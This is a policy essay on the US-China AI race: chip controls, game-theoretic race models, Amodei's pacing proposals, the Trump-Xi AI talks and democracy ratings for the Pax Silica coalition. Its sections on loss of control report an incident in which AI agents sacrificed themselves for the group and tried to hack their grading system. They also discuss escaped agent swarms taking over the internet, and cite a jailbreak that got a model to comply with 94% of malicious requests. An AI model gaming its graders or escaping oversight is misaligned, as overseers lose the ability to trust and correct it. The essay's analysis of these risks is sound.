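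If better methods account for most of the recent progress in AI, a coalition has to protect its methods as well as its chips, and methods are much easier to take. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to each other, and competitors can use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of another model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that if China stayed competitive, the most likely reason would be poor protection of American research secrets.

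The importance of experiments also affects how well the November rule will work. A Chinese company limited to 760 H100s would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule should make such runs very difficult in rented data centres. Experiments are smaller, and developers can run many of them separately. A company that rented 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres would have 14,000 chips for research without exceeding the limit in any of them. The rule counts chips together when data centres share work over a network, but officials would have to find out which data centres do this.

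How many months of lead an advantage in chips provides also depends on how fast AI is improving. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that with stronger controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If Chinese laboratories knew all the same methods and devoted the same share of their chips to training, their models would be as good as American models were when American laboratories had an eleventh of their present "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. That would be a lead of 21 months if effective compute grows fourfold each year, about 12 months if it grows tenfold, and between eight and nine months if it grows thirtyfold. Faster progress would therefore make Anthropic's target harder to reach with chips alone, although a lead of eight months would be worth more if progress were that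 fast.

The fact that China is still close to the frontier does not settle whether the controls work. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and believes that China would fall behind if the United States stopped them. That is plausible, but it lets the company take a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening. The November rule should be a better test. Much of the training for models released in early 2027 will have happened before the rule took effect, so any change will probably not show until later that year. If officials enforce the rule and Chinese models are still about three months behind at the end of 2027, it will be difficult to blame rented chips, and a lead of 12 to 24 months will look much less achievable.

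## Whether pursuing a lead reduces the danger or adds to it

The fourth premise is that a lead would prevent AI-enabled tyranny at acceptable risk. But a coalition could get a year or more ahead and still leave everyone in more danger than before, mainly because hurried developers could lose control of their systems or a frightened rival could start a war.

### The suicide race

Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks that trying to gain a lead would itself be disastrous. The entente strategy calls for building more capable models quickly. Tegmark argues that China would then do the same, and that both sides would cut corners on safety to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task at least as well as a person. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either built AGI,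 whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark's argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Most work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend, trains language models not to say harmful things. Tegmark thinks this is very different from training them not to want harmful things, and compares the current training to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think AI smarter than people could take over, and differ from him only in expecting to keep it under control.

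Tegmark challenged readers to produce a plan for controlling AGI. One commenter suggested training models from early on with large artificial datasets that illustrate human values. Tegmark answered that the plan had no proofs and lacked the numerical estimate of the remaining risk that regulators require for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors.

Instead of the entente, Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, such as developing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines. A company could not release AGI until it had shown, with numbers, that people could control it. The rules would also cover the development of the riskiest systems. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and then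 to press other countries to follow.

The tool-AI plan requires little trust at first, because no government wants to lose control of its own AI, and a dictator would have the most to lose personally. But each government would judge its own systems, and a regulator might call a system controllable because the country's leaders badly wanted it. Tools have also become harder to tell apart from AGI since Tegmark wrote in 2024, because commercial models now work as agents.

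Tegmark's plan would do nothing about today's repression, because it would still allow controllable systems that help officials achieve specific goals, as the police platform in Xinjiang did. Permanent repression, however, would probably take something close to AGI, which no country would have while the pause lasted. If China kept to the rules, the plan could hold off permanent repression for as long as a coalition's lead would, and without a race. But the democracies would have given up their lead without gaining that protection if China cheated.

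### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Proponents of a coalition reply that close races are more dangerous, and that a side with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. In its May paper, Anthropic warned that if Chinese laboratories were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing. Governments might also hesitate to regulate, for fear of falling behind.

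Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful too. By its count, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had disclosed tests of whether their models would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

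These figures mostly concern misuse, and they are a good reason to expect that criminals and terrorists would get more help from AI if Chinese companies led. They show little about which country's companies would be more likely to lose control of their models. A model might refuse every question about nerve gas and still have aims that its developers did not intend. The most alarming loss of control in 2026 that Amodei describes, the attack by OpenAI's agents, happened at an American company. He says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese companies may also have had such incidents and not disclosed them.

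A lead over China also doesn't give any American company a lead over the others. If OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart, each has a reason to hurry, no matter how far behind DeepSeek is.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much caution a lead allows. In their model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would be equally bad for everyone.

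Teams also differ in their enmity, e, which measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win, but only by choosing a safety below s − d. Its expected value from winning that way is therefore just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as

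s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety of d/e, capped at 1.

| Lead | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

With a lead of 0.3 and a follower whose enmity is 0.5, the leader can be twice as careful as its lead alone would allow. The follower could overtake the leader only by accepting a chance of disaster above 70%, and it would rather see a fairly careful rival win.

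The model partly supports proponents, since a bigger lead means more safety if nothing else changes. But the last two rows show that a coalition could double its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and end up less safe if enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. Enmity could rise if the coalition gets ahead by cutting off the follower's chips, surrounding it with enemies and demanding that it democratise, because the follower may come to see defeat as the end of its regime. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave autocrats in power and promise not to attack them should raise enmity less than Amodei's.

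In the model, a lead of 0.3 means that the leader is ahead by 30% of the extra work full safety would require. Converting that to months depends on how long the work would take. If it took two years, a 12-month lead would be 0.5 and a three-month lead about 0.13. If it took ten years, a 12-month lead would be only 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster would equal the lead. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about whether a lead is worth having because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

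Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams and more information can each add to the danger. Suppose two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety of 0.3. If both capabilities are public, safety averages only 0.2, because teams that know they are almost level take hardly any precautions. Better measurements of the gap between China and the United States might therefore make a close race more dangerous.

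The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses once, the first to finish takes everything, and the teams can't sign agreements, inspect each other or attack each other. The model is most useful for showing that the size of a lead and the fear it causes have to be considered together, which Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 don't do.

### Why a rival might not wait

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a Chinese government that understands this has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting there first, by sabotage or war if necessary. They also argue that a race would make loss of control more likely, and that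 the winning government might use its new power against its own democracy.

FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, suggested in a 2025 report cited by Bauschard that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests elsewhere or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window". An attack on Taiwan would be an obvious choice for a government losing a contest over chips, because it would destroy or cut off much of the coalition's chip supply.

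Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is near, or that it would be decisive. In that case they would have little reason to start a war over it, but they would also be less likely to race, and gaining a lead would be less urgent. The danger would come if they changed their minds while the American lead was large and still growing.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice facing the two countries as a trust dilemma. The table gives scores for the United States in an invented example.

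| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 8 | 3 |

The best outcome is for both countries to hold back, and the United States should do so if it is confident that China will. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States scores 10p on average by holding back and 8p + 3(1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better when p is above 60%. Inspections that raised American confidence from 50% to 70% would therefore change the right decision from racing to holding back. The same is true for China if its scores are similar.

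If racing alone scored 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would do better by racing no matter what China did, and inspections would be useful only if they came with penalties. Whether the right number is 8 or 12 depends mostly on how likely it is that a country without competitors would lose control of its superintelligence. Tegmark would put the number far below 8. Someone who expects a careful leader to keep control could reasonably put it above 10.

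### Weighing tyranny against loss of control

Suppose that seeking a lead would cut the chance of lasting tyranny by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of loss of control by 5. The policy would reduce expected harm overall only if lasting tyranny would be more than half as bad as loss of control. If the policy cut the chance of tyranny by only 2 points and still raised the chance of loss of control by 5, tyranny would have to be more than two and a half times as bad. Proponents who think a lead reduces both dangers don't face this trade-off, but their case depends on being right about alignment as well as about China.

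The calculation uses changes in probability, which people easily confuse with the probabilities themselves. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei puts the chance of "eternal authoritarianism" at 50–75% if nobody intervenes, well above his estimate for an AI catastrophe. That might explain why Amodei and Tegmark disagree. But someone could accept those figures and still oppose a race if they thought a lead would only delay the tyranny by a year or two.

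How T compares with L depends heavily on how long the tyranny would last. Suppose that loss of control means human extinction, which has a value of 0, and that a free future has a value of 1. A tyranny that never ended would be more than half as bad as extinction if life under it were worth less than half as much as life in freedom, which many people would accept. But if every year counts equally, a tyranny that filled the first 1,000 years of a 100,000-year future would remove at most 1% of that future's value, unless life under it were worse than not existing at all. On these assumptions, the case for accepting a higher risk of extinction holds only if repression would be literally permanent or close to it.

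In 1958, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers compared similar outcomes, with nuclear war in place of AI. In *Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen*, translated as *The Future of Mankind*, he wrote that the atom bomb threatened life itself and totalitarian rule threatened everything that made life worth living. He thought people might one day have to risk nuclear war to prevent totalitarian rule. But he didn't think anyone could make that decision in advance by calculation, and the same caution applies to the numbers above.

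The American philosopher Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued about it that year in the magazine *The New Leader*. Russell held that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable disarmament agreement, the West should disarm alone, even if that led to Communist domination of the world. He reasoned that tyrannies had softened or fallen before, and that people who were still alive could recover their freedom. Hook replied that survival was not the highest value, and that a West known to prefer surrender would invite demands to surrender. He thought there would probably be no war if the Soviet leaders believed that the West would fight.

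AI weakens both arguments. Russell's argument assumed that tyranny is temporary. If machines could replace the police and screen every official, his main reason for accepting defeat would disappear, and someone who shared his values might end up agreeing with Hook. But Hook's argument relied on deterrence. A threat of nuclear war can prevent war by frightening the other side, so it may never have to be carried out. A country that hurries to build an AI system it can't control takes the risk by building it, and showing resolve would not deter the system.

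Russell had taken a very different position in the 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb. He wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. This was an early entente strategy, since it would have used a temporary lead to obtain a permanent settlement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, before it had agreed to international control.

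The dispute also bears on the race model, in which a trailing government that agrees with Hook has an enmity near 1. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If Chinese officials feel the same way about an American victory, then even a large American lead gives the United States little more time for safety than the length of the lead.

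### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei thought that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, because autocracies would keep going. By September he wanted to slow it. In the OpenAI incident, agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The incident persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

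Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as banks already have government supervisors working inside them. The evaluators could then examine how the company trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not other companies did. Amodei intended the proposal as a first step towards agreements among companies and then among governments. Companies would need government help to reach agreements where competition law stood in the way, and democracies would have to be able to check that authoritarian governments were complying with theirs.

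He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei would have the democracies slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead of China, so the size of their lead limits how much of that time they can take. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He says projects associated with the CCP would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily.

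The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which Amodei wrote because American companies were not preventing those risks well enough. The limit on slowing down is also stricter than it looks. In the race model, a leader that gives up exactly its lead faces a follower with an enmity of 1. Against a less hostile follower, it could slow down further, because the follower would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly. Amodei's rule makes sense if the Chinese leadership would accept almost any risk of disaster to avoid losing. He may believe that, but his hope of bargaining with Beijing rests on a less bleak assumption.

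The lead is also much too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. Even counting unreleased American models, it was probably only about five months in early December, less than half the shorter period he had in mind. Estimates of the lead vary so much that it would be hard to know when to stop slowing down. If American companies slowed by eight months and the true lead was three, they would end up five months behind.

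They might be able to go further if Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says. A slowdown in America would then leave those laboratories with less to copy, so they would slow down too.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, set out principles for legislation, including a mandatory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants this wait to last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over China, but the delay does not slow Anthropic's American competitors.

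Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this falls far short. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

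Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A week later he said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). So he and Lifland both want an agreement with Beijing but disagree about whether America should stop first.

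Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. But Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's wider strategy of staying at the frontier so that its competitors copy its safety practices. He thinks it encourages them to race to superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate.

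Anthropic had commercial reasons to like the September plan, since a shared limit on the pace of development would make it harder for its American rivals to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. But Karpf reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who had the most to lose from an agreement that favoured Anthropic, had both responded positively.

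### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump responded to the essay by saying that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed and called slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or making the open-weight model that everybody else builds on, and thinks Amodei's plan would obstruct both. Inspections and release tests would delay superintelligence, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. He argues that China already leads in open models. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology.

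The point about dependence is serious, but Leavy's two ways of winning work against each other. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the Chinese army could download it too, and the lead would be gone. His argument about superintelligence assumes that the country that builds it will be able to control it. If that's wrong, getting there first is no advantage, and if it's only doubtful, some delay is worth accepting. The hawks have a stronger argument about verification. American companies that let evaluators in would be slowing down in public, while Chinese companies could keep their best models secret.

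Chinese critics also attacked the essay, which had asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

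Anthropic's answer to Xiang is that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The history of nuclear arms control gives this mixed support. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and signed its first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when the two were roughly equal. But countries with equal forces also failed to agree for many years in between, and AI could advance too fast to allow a long wait.

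### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments started talking about AI in the autumn of 2026, although the American lead was far smaller than Anthropic wanted. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue on what they called "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

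In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

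Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect that day, and that the dispute over export controls remained unresolved.

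If a swarm of escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for an act of war, but a quick warning through an alert channel could still stop it from retaliating. Exchanging test methods could help Chinese laboratories improve the safety practices that Anthropic criticises. Resolving the trust dilemma, however, requires a way for each country to check whether the other is holding back, and neither measure provides one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against ruling out much larger efforts, because political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

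In the most specific result from Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it could be a weak safeguard if the human has 20 seconds to approve a target, as Israeli analysts reportedly sometimes did with Lavender. The agreement also covers only military decisions, so a government could keep it and still let machines do the work of its police.

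## Which governments count as democratic partners

A coalition that shares chips with democracies and withholds them from autocracies has to decide which countries count as democracies. The best-known ratings come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since the 1970s. Neither designed its ratings for allocating computing power. V-Dem does not place the United States in its top category, so a coalition that admitted only countries in that category would exclude it.

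### How V-Dem and Freedom House rate countries

V-Dem asks experts detailed questions about each country, such as how much the government censors the media and whether the legislature can investigate the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its chief executive. An electoral autocracy has them, but they are not free and fair, or people lack the freedom of speech and association needed to make them so. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and protects those freedoms. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties.

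By one count, the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. The democracies held 26% of the world's people, including 7% in the 31 liberal democracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

Freedom House scores each country's political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and labels the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. About 45% of countries are Free, according to Richter (2026) in *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*. They contain 21% of the world's people, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*.

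India is the main reason these population shares are so low. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House has called it Partly Free since 2021. If V-Dem reclassified India as a democracy, the share of people living in democracies would rise from 26% to about 44%. India is hard to classify. Narendra Modi's party lost its majority in the 2024 election and has needed allies to govern since, so voters can still weaken the government. But V-Dem's lower rating also reflects what happens between elections, including pressure on journalists and civil society.

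In 2025, the United States fell out of V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. The largest fall was in Congress's ability to restrain the president, while the scores for elections hardly changed. Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points, to its lowest ever, but still rates it Free. Britain, Canada and Israel are also outside V-Dem's top category, though given the margin of error, all four countries might belong there. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are in the top category. A coalition of liberal democracies would therefore include the countries that make the best chips and chipmaking machines, but exclude the United States, which is supposed to lead it.

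Some researchers question ratings that depend on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng used objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. The disagreement would matter much more if a country could lose access to AI chips because of a bad rating, and governments would also start to lobby the raters. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that its staff had altered data in favour of China and Saudi Arabia, even though those rankings mostly affected a country's reputation with investors.

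Even perfect ratings would go out of date. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next two decades. The risk to any one country was low, but if 25 Free countries formed a coalition and each ran the same risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose the rating within ten years would be about 80%. The coalition would need a way to expel members, and any government it expelled would already have the chips.

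### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an actual coalition is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in Washington in December 2025. The declaration, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits them to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF.

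Members do not have to be democracies. V-Dem classifies Singapore, one of the seven founders, as an electoral autocracy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both closed autocracies, joined in January 2026. India, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and El Salvador joined later, bringing the number of autocracies to seven. Because India is so large, most people in the member countries live under governments that V-Dem considers autocratic.

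| Country | What it offers | V-Dem category for 2025 | Place in Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading models, chip design | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Founder |
| Japan | Chip materials and equipment | Liberal democracy | Founder |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Liberal democracy | Founder |
| Israel | Chip design | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Founder |
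| Singapore | Chip manufacturing and trade | Electoral autocracy | Founder |
| Netherlands | Machines that print circuits | Liberal democracy | Member |
| UAE and Qatar | Energy and capital | Closed autocracies | Members |
| India | Engineers and a huge market | Electoral autocracy | Member |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's best chips | Liberal democracy | Observer |

Taiwan's position is the strangest. It makes the chips the initiative depends on, and V-Dem rates it as more democratic than the United States, but it is only an observer, probably because most members do not recognise it as a state.

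Pax Silica's sponsors never presented it as a club of democracies, so none of this breaks a promise. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of "trusted partners" that can compete with China. In November 2026 an inner circle of ten governments signed a further declaration, on stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. This group is no more democratic than the wider one. V-Dem counts four of the ten signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) as autocracies: India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE.

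Washington has been more demanding about China. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. In August the State Department drafted a letter warning them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes a line from the draft, "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, noted that the letter was unsent and not a binding decision. The Jerusalem Post reported that Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, had already joined both groups.

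The June statement also had a condition of sorts, in that its signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The coalition in Amodei's June plan would need very different commitments.

### Data centres in the Gulf

American companies are also building some of the world's largest data centres in Gulf monarchies. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined a one-gigawatt project there called Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, chairs their local partner, G42. In Saudi Arabia, which has not joined Pax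 Silica, Elon Musk's company xAI planned a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, a state-owned firm. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adopt its products, to spread what it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI defines this as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, which include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The programme's first project was Stargate UAE. The UAE bans political parties, and Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence operatives had helped it hack the phones of dissidents and journalists.

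There is a reasonable defence of the label. A model from an American company comes with that company's rules on surveillance, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks them. Emiratis can also ask it questions that a Chinese model might refuse to answer. But this defence is about the supplier, and whether the AI is democratic in OpenAI's own sense depends on what the customer does with it, and on whether the company would really cut off a government that was hosting its data centre.

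The UAE's supply of chips is already large relative to its population. If, as in the earlier calculation about China, one copy of a powerful model could keep track of a thousand people and needed eight chips, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 could run about 4,400 copies, enough to watch 4.4 million people. The UAE has about 11 million residents, of whom only around a million are citizens. A one-gigawatt data centre holds roughly half a million chips, enough to watch all the residents five times over.

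In his January 2026 essay, Amodei worried that non-democratic countries with large data centres might seize them and use the AI in them for their own purposes. He worried about these countries less than about China, because they cannot develop frontier models themselves. That is a good reason to think they would not dominate other countries, but their governments might still use the AI to repress their own people.

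### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic has had to decide whether its objection to autocracies rules out accepting their investment. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

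Amodei treated money and computing power differently. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He wanted investors to have no say in the company, though he recognised that its hope of further investment could give them some soft power over it.

The distinction is real, since a shareholder without a vote cannot use Anthropic's models to read people's messages. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company two months later, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, helped lead a funding round in February 2026. But Amodei reasoned in the memo that rivals were already taking Gulf money, so Anthropic would only fall behind by refusing. He rejects the same argument when others use it to defend selling chips to China.

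### Three possible membership rules

A coalition could choose its members by their type of government, by their alignment with the United States, or by their conduct, meaning verified abstention from AI-powered repression. The choice matters a great deal for the UAE, India and Brazil. V-Dem puts Brazil in the same category as the United States, with the same chance of actually being a liberal democracy, but Brazil has not joined Pax Silica. Because the UAE, India and Brazil all belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia, alignment here means joining American AI arrangements and staying out of Chinese ones.

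| Rule | UAE | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Excluded | Excluded, by V-Dem's rating | Admitted |
| Alignment | Admitted | Admitted, if it avoids China's group | Excluded for now |
| Conduct | Excluded on its record | Unclear | Possible, with inspection |

Selecting partners by type of government offers some protection against future rulers as well as present ones, because voters can remove them. In Brazil, the intelligence agency allegedly used phone-tracking software on judges and political opponents under President Jair Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro then lost an election, and the federal police investigated the agency. An autocracy with a clean record offers no such protection, because its people cannot vote out a ruler who later turns to repression. The drawback is that this rule would expel India, which many governments see as the most important counterweight to China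 in Asia, because of a contested rating.

Alignment is the rule Washington comes closest to applying. It is easy to check, since a government has either joined China's organisation or not, and it serves the aim of keeping chips from China. But it gives a country no reason to treat its own people better, and it may put off potential partners. NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) describes both powers pressing governments that have long refused to take sides. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica good and overdue but doubted that it should force a choice, because many governments already fear depending on the United States and do not know how long Trump's policies will last. Even the UAE's goal is "strategic autonomy", according to an official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress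 strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

A conduct rule, like the one in Amodei's June plan, fits the fear of permanent repression best because it would target the repression itself. But inspectors would have to determine whether a government uses its camera network to find murderers or protesters, and the same cameras can do both. India shows how hard it can be to establish the facts. In 2021, journalists reported that someone had put Pegasus, Israeli spyware sold to governments, on the phones of Indian reporters and politicians. India's Supreme Court appointed a committee to investigate. The committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined, could not say whether it was Pegasus, and reported that the government had not cooperated.

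Inspection might work better for powerful AI than for today's tools. The detention system in Xinjiang ran on crude rules and needed little computing power, so counting chips would not have revealed it. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents to read everyone's messages would need a large data centre, and if an American company ran it, the company could see who was using most of the chips. The UAE has proposed a system that would give "verifiable visibility into the location, control and authorized use" of American chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. This would help to catch chips on their way to China. Detecting repression would also require the coalition to forbid some uses by the host government and to inspect what the security services were running, which few governments, democratic or not, would allow.

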